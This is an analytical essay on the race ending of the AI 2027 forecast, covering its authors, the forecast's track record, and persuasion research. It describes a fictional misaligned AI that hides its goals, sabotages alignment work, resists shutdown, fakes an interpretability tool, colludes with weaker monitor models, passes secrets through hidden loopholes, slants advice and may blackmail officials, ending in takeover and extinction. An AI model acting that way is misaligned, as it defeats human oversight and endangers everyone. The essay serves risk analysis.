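# How superintelligence leads to human extinction in the race ending of AI 2027

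## The scenario and the point where the race ending begins

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a dated story, of how artificial intelligence could develop from mid-2025. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, wins the trust of the company that built it and of the American government. People give it factories and weapons, it merges with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a weaker system that it can monitor better, and humans stay in control, but that control is held by a small committee of executives and officials.

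Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the group wanted to work through what an AI takeover would look like, because many people said one might happen but few had done this. Takeover means AI systems gaining control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. A story with dates is easier to check against events than an argument about possibilities, but it also makes far more claims that can turn out wrong, so it matters which of them the ending depends on.

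### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a lower-effort scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, relies heavily on that record but also lists misses. The export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted, and the expected rise in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, a group that advises policymakers, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, produced the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander joined part-time in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts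 in a livelier style, but he takes no credit for the forecast itself.

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the text and started over, "many times" according to the foreword. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (wargames in which people play the main actors) and comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work.

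The authors wrote the race ending first. They say that they were not steering towards any particular outcome and that this one seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending, from the same branching point, to show the most likely way for humans to stay in control. Lifland told Filan that they also had two endings because a single one might have made readers think the authors were more certain of extinction than they were. The group tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months of delay were too short to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. They could not make the geopolitics of a longer pause seem realistic, so the slowdown ending depends partly on luck, because a short delay has to be enough.

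A writer who works forward like this and always picks the most likely next event ends up with a story that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. It probably won't happen in a particular month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. AI 2027 therefore includes some unlikely events, and Lifland now thinks it probably includes too few. As a result, a critic can correctly say that almost any single event in the story probably won't happen.

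### What the authors claim for it

The title has misled people because 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians (the year by which they gave even odds) were later. A median can fall after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until it leaves humans far behind, was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered. The authors added a note on the mode to the website in November 2025. Two months later, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead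 (2026) corrected newspapers that had compared the old most likely year with newer median forecasts, which makes any delay look larger than it is.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are also less confident about later parts of the story. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the AIs in the story accelerate the research that produces them, so past trends are no longer much of a guide. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their pace for that year roughly a median guess and think it plausible that actual progress would be up to about five times slower or faster. The entire race ending comes after the October 2027 branch, where they warn that from that point on they are guessing at the strategy of systems that outdo the best humans in most domains. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

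According to Lifland, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions of whether the AI is misaligned (pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it) and how far the government gets involved. They also had to pick specific details that they did not expect to come true, including the AI's goals. In the story, the AI comes to value things that help with almost any aim, such as knowledge and influence, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

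### How the forecast has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, but most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The leading American company was zero to two months ahead of its American competitors, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

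By August the estimate had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures used and how they are combined. At 75%, the automation of coding slips only from the start of 2027 to mid-2027, because the 1.75 years counted from publication become about 2.3 (1.75 divided by 0.75). Stretching the entire story in the same way would move the killing from mid-2030 to early 2032. This is an arithmetic extrapolation rather than a forecast, since there is no particular reason for factories and treaties to be delayed in proportion to coding.

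The clearest miss concerns China. In the story, Beijing begins in mid-2026 to merge its AI companies into one national project and direct most new chips to it. Lifland and colleagues concede that this does not seem to have happened. This matters more to the race ending than a benchmark score, because fear of a close Chinese rival decides the key vote. But they find that China's actual lag, about seven months by one index, is close to the six months in the scenario. In the story, the gap narrows to two months largely because Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Lifland and colleagues also judge that Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet earned the security rating that OpenBrain holds by mid-2026, although their protection of weights alone may be better.

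Their forecasts lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again. The milestone they now track is the Automated Coder, when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, citing faster-than-expected progress in coding agents. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. In it, Brendan Halstead, who did not work on the original scenario, gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would delay the real dates.

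The authors are grading their own scenario, and the grades cover only the part that extends known trends. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 are decent evidence about the timing of automated coding, but very weak evidence about what officials and a superintelligence would do to each other in 2029.

### From automated research to the 6–4 vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company leading the AI race, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AIs to do AI research. By March 2027 they code better than the best humans, and in September the company has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. About 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could distinguish honest claims from honest-looking ones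 only in a narrow domain where claims could be checked, so Agent-4 learned to succeed and to look honest. Its goals are to keep doing research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown. It hides these goals from OpenBrain and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-3, the previous model, finds some evidence of the deception. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests they had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

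The safety team sets out the evidence in a memo and asks the company to suspend Agent-4. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Amid the outcry, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious chance of takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, the decision-makers also have a self-interested motive, because they stand to lose a lot of power if research slows. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem. Agent-4, now more careful, designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe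 for Agent-4.

### The route from November 2027

| Date | Setting | What happens | What humans can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Company | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally, and the committee grants it more and more autonomy | Halt the project, if they see a reason to |
| December 2027 | Government | Cabinet-level officials, powerful members of Congress and military leaders come to rely on Agent-5 | Probably still switch it off; the authors call this the last month with any plausible chance of control |
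| 2028 | Military and factories | Agent-5 enters the armed forces and directs construction in special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary regulation; it reaches a secret understanding with DeepCent-2, China's misaligned AI | Refuse its large proposals, though they almost never do |
| 2029 | Treaty | The United States and China agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the goals of both | Keep their offices and titles |
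| Early 2030 | Expansion | The robot economy (factories, mines and power plants that AI and robots run and multiply) outgrows its zones and spreads into areas where people live | Grant permission, which captured governments do |
| Mid-2030 | Killing | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | Nothing |
| 2035 | Space | Robots have spread through the solar system and put rings of satellites around the sun | No humans remain, only stored genomes and brain scans |

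The killing comes about two and a half years after the last plausible chance to control the AIs. Lifland told Filan that the AIs are in no rush, so they wait until they are almost certain to survive without people.

### Necessary steps, replaceable steps and incidental details

Each event in the table is a necessary step, a replaceable step or an incidental detail. Removing a necessary step would leave humans in control or alive. A replaceable step has an effect that the outcome requires, but another event could have the same effect. An incidental detail can be removed without changing the outcome. For a traveller flying abroad, a passport is necessary, a taxi to the airport is replaceable because a train would also work, and the colour of the suitcase is incidental.

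Whether a step is necessary or replaceable depends partly on how broadly one describes it. To catch a flight, a traveler has to get to the airport, but could do so without the seven o'clock taxi. Similarly, if Agent-4's particular mix of goals has a 15% chance of arising, the ending could still be more likely than that, because other goals might also lead an AI to push humans aside. A critic therefore has to argue that the total probability across all such goals is small, and showing that AI 2027's version is unlikely isn't enough. Lifland makes a similar point about the biological weapon. He told Filan that once misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them, the outcome is "overdetermined", meaning that more than one route would be enough to bring it about, and the weapon is simply the mechanism that AI 2027 describes.

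If the killing in mid-2030 were removed from the scenario, people would live on without power, so that step is necessary for extinction but not for takeover.

The 6–4 vote to press on is necessary for extinction only if a few months are long enough to build a superintelligence that is loyal to its overseers. They are long enough in the slowdown ending, which starts from the same evidence and the same committee but has the committee decide differently. One member changing sides would have produced a tie. If building a loyal superintelligence takes years, however, the committee can vote to pause in October and face the same question again in the spring, with DeepCent closer or ahead. Any later decision to press on would then lead to the same outcome.

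## How Agent-5 wins the trust of its company and of government

By November 2027, the Oversight Committee has already voted to keep trusting OpenBrain's AIs. Agent-5 therefore only has to keep the committee's ten members from reconsidering that decision, and then make itself useful to the officials they answer to.

### Inside the company, November 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally after "some debate on alignment and control issues". It runs as 400,000 copies with a shared memory. Each copy surpasses the best human genius at AI research by twice as much as that genius surpasses an ordinary OpenBrain scientist. No group of people can match Agent-5 at office politics. Nobody has trained it specifically for politics, but it learns quickly and can read the company's emails and Slack messages.

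The company has had months to get used to taking advice from its AIs. From June, executives consulted Agent-3 on how to divide resources and handle the government, and they grew less sceptical as its short-term suggestions worked out. That record is good evidence of competence but poor evidence of honesty on questions whose answers arrive years later, which are the questions a misaligned adviser has most reason to mislead them about. Fewer people are also left to object, because in May the company used new security rules to push out some employees who sympathised with AI safety, fearing that they would become whistleblowers.

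Agent-5 has a good sense of what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and it makes sure that none appears. It also supplies plenty of evidence that it knows will reassure the committee. AI 2027 gives the example, in a footnote, of a fake interpretability tool. Interpretability tools are supposed to read an AI's thoughts from its internal activity. The fake one gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. It is convincing because people trust an instrument after trying it on cases where they know the answer. Nobody at OpenBrain independently knows what Agent-5 is thinking, so nobody can check the tool's report on it, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

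OpenBrain still monitors Agent-5 using Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4, but Agent-4 is colluding with its successor and the other two are obsolete. Agent-2, the weakest of the three, does most of the monitoring, mainly because of cost. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less capable model. Agent-3 doesn't understand the techniques that produced Agent-5 well enough to build a smarter version of itself with them, and asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to build their own monitor would defeat the purpose. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. It doesn't show people faked code, because the risk of discovery would be too high, but they can't understand the real code even though they can read all of it.

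The committee is easy to persuade because it has already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. But a quiet month is evidence only against a careless disloyal AI, since a careful one would also avoid incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee member is 40% sure that the AI is disloyal, and that a loyal AI would get through a month without an alarming incident 95% of the time. If a disloyal AI would cause an incident in half of all months, one quiet month should lower the member's suspicion to about 26%. If a disloyal AI would also stay quiet 95% of the time, suspicion should stay at 40%. Agent-4 had just had a warning in October and had become more careful, so the committee should have expected a quiet month whether or not the AI was loyal.

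Teams of Agent-5 copies also build prototypes to show what it could do with more autonomy. It could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, develop very profitable products and lobby the government for OpenBrain. Working with the armed forces, it could do weapons research, carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race outright. The committee is jubilant and grants it more autonomy in all these areas. The committee also keeps the monitoring system in place, which probably makes the decision feel safer than it is.

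### The pause that America turns down

DeepCent has meanwhile slipped from two months behind to three. The Chinese leader now wants a pause, because he understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government and because Chinese safety researchers have presented him with a frightening case for AI misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty, and most of the American public favours negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he has no reason to stop when America is winning. He agrees, and the race continues.

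In October, opponents of a slowdown argue that it would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty, both of which seem extreme and unlikely. China offers the treaty a month later, but by then the argument against stopping has changed. It was first that DeepCent, two months behind, was too close. Now DeepCent is three months behind and the argument is that America should continue because it is winning, so it is hard to think of a gap at which people who reason this way would agree to pause.

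A real administration would have better reasons to hesitate than the President gives. The side that is behind gains most from a pause, and inspectors would need time to verify that the other side's data centres had really stopped. Still, it would be reckless for a government to defy public opinion and reject unprecedented concessions without any talks. AI 2027 doesn't attribute the refusal to manipulation by Agent-5.

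Accepting the offer might not have saved them either. If the treaty banned new models but let existing ones run, Agent-5 would still be in place, reading everyone's email and very possibly advising on the treaty's text. A treaty that switched off Agent-5 would leave humans in control for as long as it lasted. For the ending to happen, Agent-5 has to stay in use, and even a fairly ambitious treaty could allow that.

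### In government, December 2027

The President had doubts of his own in August. He was used to flatterers who later betrayed him, and he wondered whether the AIs might be doing the same. He also asked whether it was safe to connect them to military command. OpenBrain, which was selling the system, told him that its AIs had been through extensive testing and were fully obedient.

By December, the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, though access is expensive and restricted. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and is as useful as the best employee anyone has ever had, working at 100 times the speed. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, losing it would soon feel as disabling as working without a laptop and being abandoned by one's best friend.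 A much wider group in government, business, the media and the military uses software and smaller AIs that Agent-5 designs.

In AI 2027, a few people refuse to use Agent-5, either for ideological reasons or because they are set in their ways. Colleagues call the first group Luddites and the second dinosaurs, though Agent-5 responds graciously. Rivals who use Agent-5 outperform both groups.

For classified work, separate groups of Agent-5 copies run on extra-secure computers and have special training in keeping secrets. But Agent-5 has built in hidden loopholes, so a copy that learns something crucial can pass it to the rest without anyone noticing. Within a few months, the copies together will know everything important in OpenBrain and the American government.

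Agent-5 uses this knowledge to subtly slant its advice and to trade favours. For example, it might tell a politician that a certain senator is interested in a measure and might cooperate if they worked with her. It mostly follows the rules, though it might blackmail an especially stubborn official if it were extremely sure it wouldn't be caught. An open coup would be riskier, because people could probably still switch it off.

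Some people notice that Agent-5 tends to play down arguments for actions that would hurt its own interests. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the public remembers that earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes never came true. By the holidays the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

### Four mechanisms

Four separate mechanisms are at work in these two months, and different things would defeat each of them.

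Agent-5 wins trust partly because people come to depend on its advice, which is good enough that even someone who doubts it would lose a lot by giving it up. Officials would depend on it less if they had a substitute that was nearly as good, such as a capable staff or another company's AI.

Competition between users adds to this, since an official who goes without the adviser also faces rivals who use it. This competitive pressure would disappear if a higher authority could enforce a ban on the adviser for everyone.

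Agent-5 also advises all sides at once, so it knows what the senator, the general and the Cabinet secretary have each said in private, whereas an ordinary adviser knows what one client wants and has to guess about the rest. It can find the deals that all three would accept and steer them towards the ones that suit it. Keeping its copies fully separate would stop this. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory shared by copies of Agent-4, so they have to write to each other in English, which people can read.

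Agent-5 controls the evidence people use to judge it. The committee relies on tools and monitors that Agent-5 has designed or can outwit, and officials get their reports through the company. An independent source of evidence would be enough to end this control, if the people running it could understand the evidence.

Competition is the least obvious of these, because it works even on people who distrust the adviser. In an invented example, two officials, Ruiz and Hale, are competing for a post that each values at 10 points. If both use the adviser or both refuse, each has a 50% chance of getting the post. If only one uses it, that person's chance is 90%. Both think the adviser may be treacherous, and that each official who uses it adds 5 percentage points to the chance that it takes over their department. Both score a takeover at −40 points. The takeover risk therefore lowers each official's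 expected score by 2 points if one of them uses the adviser, and by 4 if both do.

| | Hale refuses | Hale uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz refuses | Ruiz 5, Hale 5 | Ruiz −1, Hale 7 |
| Ruiz uses it | Ruiz 7, Hale −1 | Ruiz 1, Hale 1 |

Whatever Hale does, Ruiz scores 2 points more by using the adviser, and the same is true for Hale. So both use it and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each by refusing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They could promise each other not to use the adviser, but either could easily hide a private conversation with it. With a hundred users, each person's use would add less to the danger while the advantage over a rival stayed the same, so each would have even less reason to hold back. The President could ban it for everybody, but he faces the same dilemma with China.

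However, if Ruiz believed that using the adviser added more than 10 percentage points to the danger, the expected loss would exceed the 4 points gained, and refusing would be the better choice. Competitive pressure therefore works only on people whose distrust is moderate. It depends on Agent-5's control of the evidence, because one clear demonstration of treachery would push many officials' estimates past that threshold at once.

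### Whether an average lobbyist could do it

Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately leave superpersuasion, the ability to convince any human of anything, out of the story. They think a superintelligence might have this ability, but they aren't sure that it would work on a typical person. They explain this in a box headed "Superpersuasion", which responds to the many people who assume that this part of the story requires a kind of hypnosis.

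In AI 2027, Agent-5 wins trust through ordinary office politics and lobbying, done extremely well. It gives better and faster advice than any other lobbyist, and it is better at predicting events. Many important people already believe a plausible account of why it is trustworthy, so it only has to produce arguments for that account and against the alternatives. These people are also busy worrying about the opposition party, voters, unemployment and China, which makes it easy to put off questioning the loyalty of a very helpful assistant.

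AI 2027 adds that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma than a typical corporate lobbyist, and that the story therefore probably underestimates what superhuman persuasion could do.

Whether that strong claim holds depends on what else a lobbyist-level Agent-5 can do. A typical lobbyist meets with an official and brings some figures and perhaps a draft amendment. The official knows who is paying the lobbyist and will probably hear from the other side the same week. Lobbyists with these skills win some fights but lose many. If Agent-5 were like that in every respect, its briefings would be mediocre and expensive.

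AI 2027 clearly means a narrower change, one that lowers only Agent-5's political skills and leaves it better than any human at research, writing software and designing weapons. On that reading, much of the dependence on Agent-5 remains. A general who finds its political judgement mediocre would still want its missile designs. But politicians would no longer depend on it for help with politics, and they decide how much autonomy it gets.

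Competition leads officials to accept the adviser only if it improves their chances enough. In the example above, an official whose chance rose from 50% to 55% would gain half a point but lose 2 points by using the adviser, so both officials would refuse it. They would accept it only if it raised the chance by more than 20 percentage points. Agent-5 might manage that even with average charm, because most of what an official's staff does is reading, drafting and analysis, which Agent-5 does very fast. How much of an advantage real officials get from AI has to be measured.

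Agent-5 needs little charm to gain influence by advising all sides at once. A lobbyist of average talent who sat in on strategy meetings at both parties, the Pentagon and the State Department would be one of the most powerful people in Washington. Most lobbyists never get that position because clients refuse to hire someone who works for their opponents. Officials accept Agent-5 advising their opponents too because they think of it as a tool with separate copies, each loyal to its user.

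The comparison with a lobbyist fails for Agent-5's control of the evidence, which takes superhuman engineering. No lobbyist could build a fake mind-reading instrument that passes every test, or hidden channels between secure copies. If Agent-5 could deceive its monitors only as well as a human could, the safety team would have a decent chance of catching it. The other three mechanisms would then weaken too, as officials learned that the AI they had been confiding in was deceptive.

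AI 2027 is right that its ending doesn't need superhuman charm, although "as it stands" goes a little too far, because the story includes hours of daily conversation with an avatar that is more engaging than any human. Those scenes and the blackmail are incidental, but Agent-5 must deceive its monitors for as long as people could still switch it off. Doubt that an AI could talk a senator into anything is therefore a weak objection to AI 2027. A better one is that people might build monitoring that Agent-5 cannot corrupt.

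### Whether a real government would go along

AI 2027 is meant as a story in which corporate lobbyists and chief executives outmanoeuvre a bumbling government, but some readers find its executive branch implausibly far-sighted. In August 2027 the executive branch draws up plans to take over the data centres of trailing companies, to attack Chinese data centres and to negotiate arms control for AI. A small group of officials even plans for an AI that goes rogue.

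AI 2027 contains support for both views. Officials make sensible plans, but the speed of progress keeps surprising them, and they rely on OpenBrain to tell them whether the AIs are loyal. This objection doesn't help someone who wants to reject the ending, because a less far-sighted government would have even fewer plans for Agent-5 to get around.

A more serious problem with the scenario is that people respond to Agent-5 too uniformly. By December nearly everyone with access relies on it for advice, and those who refuse lose out. Governments contain people whose job is to oppose one another, and some of them have good reasons not to rely on the same adviser as everyone else.

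The opposition party is the clearest case. In October Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, and many opposition legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. Public opinion is on their side. In July 60% of Americans disapproved of OpenBrain and 25% approved, and by October 20% named AI as the country's most important problem. Two months later politics is friendlier and less partisan, even though a presidential election is eleven months away and a party could campaign on switching the AI off. AI 2027 never returns to the subpoenas in the race ending, and a booming economy and some well-placed favours seem a weak explanation for such a quick change.

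AI 2027 could be defended on the grounds that opposition leaders are using Agent-5 too, and that those who refuse run worse campaigns, but this assumes the administration would let its opponents share its best adviser. A partisan White House might well prefer to keep Agent-5 to itself. Opposition leaders would then be weaker, but Agent-5 would not know their plans, and they would have nothing to lose by demanding an investigation.

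Judges are not on the list of people who talk to Agent-5 in December, so courts may be the part of the state it influences least. But they are badly placed to help, because a court needs someone to bring a case and evidence to decide it on. The leaked memo is a start, but most of the other evidence is technical, secret and controlled by OpenBrain's AIs. A judge can order a temporary halt within days if the danger looks concrete enough. A suspicion that the AI is pretending is hard to prove in that time, and the government would argue that a halt threatened national security.

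Rival agencies have better tools for detecting whether copies of Agent-5 share information. An intelligence service has good reason to worry that its secrets are reaching another department, and it knows how to look for leaks. It could give its own copies of Agent-5 an invented secret and watch whether copies elsewhere changed their advice. This test might fail, because the copies pass on only what is crucial and might recognise that they are being tested. But Agent-5 would have to recognise such tests every time, across many agencies, and a single failure would give the people worried about it the hard evidence they lacked in October.

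An agency could also get a second opinion from another company's AI. In the story, OpenBrain is so far ahead that no American rival has an AI of similar quality. The real lead in 2025 was smaller, so a second adviser would be easier to find at first. That might change, because at Agent-4's pace of research even a two-month lead would equal more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The second adviser might also be misaligned, but it would not automatically have an interest in hiding Agent-5's misalignment.

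Agent-5 doesn't need to win over all of these institutions in 2027, because it is already running inside OpenBrain and will keep running unless someone with authority orders a halt. A government too divided to act therefore doesn't hinder Agent-5 and may even help it. But in 2028 Agent-5 needs new permissions for weapons and factories, and any agency, committee or court that can refuse them could stall the plan.

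## What is known about AI persuasion and officials' reliance on AI

In AI 2027, officials trust Agent-5 partly because of what it tells them and partly because they can no longer manage without it. Since late 2024, researchers have measured AI persuasion in some detail, but they have measured dependence on AI much less well. Most participants in these studies were members of the public, and a Cabinet secretary with a staff and a budget to defend may react differently.

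### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants in the treatment group rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

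A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1). Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Size mattered less than training: ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points, while the March version of GPT-4o beat an August 2024 version of about the same size by 3.5. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. This made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

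Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4 points on average. This is weak evidence against the idea that Agent-5 could read someone's emails and find the exact words to persuade them. But the models in the experiments had only a person's stated views and some demographic facts, far less than an inbox contains.

A model told to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, shifting listeners' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

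This also made the models' claims less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the March version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

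### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AIs and skilled people persuade others. (The preprint first came out in June 2026 as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans".) The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

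| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 online workers and debaters was reliably better than the average AI. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, they reached 9.7 points, still about four behind the AI.

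When the researchers held the AIs to human length and speed, they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AIs wrote 294 words almost instantly without these limits. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

In the last experiment, participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, and they might do better in person.

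When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The extra willingness to donate had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

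### One changed mind and a captured government

A 13-point shift is large for a conversation of about 15 minutes. Someone who started at 45 out of 100 would end up at 58 and now support the policy. Among people who had opposed the position they were assigned to hear, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. But the person who moved from 45 to 58 would be back at about 47 by the following year.

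This fading matters less for a government than it might seem. In AI 2027, officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, so it doesn't have to rely on a conversation from ten months ago. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. A decision can also outlast the opinion behind it. If the Oversight Committee gives Agent-5 a new power while six members are enthusiastic, the power stays in force after their enthusiasm fades, until someone acts to revoke it.

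Other differences weaken the comparison. The participants volunteered for paid surveys, heard one side of the argument and had at most £1 at stake. Officials hear from opponents and their own staff, and can lose their careers if they are wrong. AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

Large institutions also tend to require several people to agree. Suppose Agent-5 needs the consent of five offices that all start out opposed, and a single conversation wins over each one 48% of the time, as in the experiments. If the offices decide independently, the chance of winning over all five is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. The real chance would be higher if the AI could keep asking or if the offices followed each other's lead, and lower if officials are harder to persuade than paid volunteers. So a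 persuader that wins half its arguments would struggle to capture a government by argument alone. Agent-5 would also need officials to depend on it and to lack independent evidence about it.

Agent-5 meets officials on video calls, where it can't deliver 300 words in a second, so it would mostly lose the main persuasive advantage of today's AIs. Officials who accepted only short written briefings might also be somewhat harder to persuade. A superintelligence would presumably have better methods than volume, but the experiments provide no evidence about those.

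AI 2027's fallback assumption that Agent-5 is only as persuasive as a typical lobbyist now looks modest for written argument, since AIs already beat champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues tested no lobbyists, though, and they allow that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they did test. They also point out that the persuaders and participants were strangers. An adviser whom an official already knows and trusts may be harder for an AI to beat, which would help human staff at first and Agent-5 once officials had come to know and trust it.

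### Bad advice, flattery and heavy use

People can depend on an adviser without harm if they notice when it is wrong, but participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments mostly did not notice. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. These experiments are weaker evidence than watching people act on wrong advice when they stand to lose something, because people with something to lose would have more reason to check.

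Flattery makes people trust an AI more. The 2025 paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports experiments in which participants had more confidence in the competence and moral integrity of sycophantic models, which agree too readily with the user. Agreeing with someone is not evidence of honesty, so a disloyal adviser could easily exploit this misplaced trust.

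People also seek out flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with AIs, and most of those given a choice picked the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not for the quality of its advice. Flattery would probably most distort officials' judgement of the AI's loyalty, because they can't test loyalty as they can a missile design.

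The evidence on emotional dependence is thinner. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the assigned conditions made no significant difference, so lonely people may seek out chatbots. Officials in the scenario are far more attached to Agent-5 than this trial can support.

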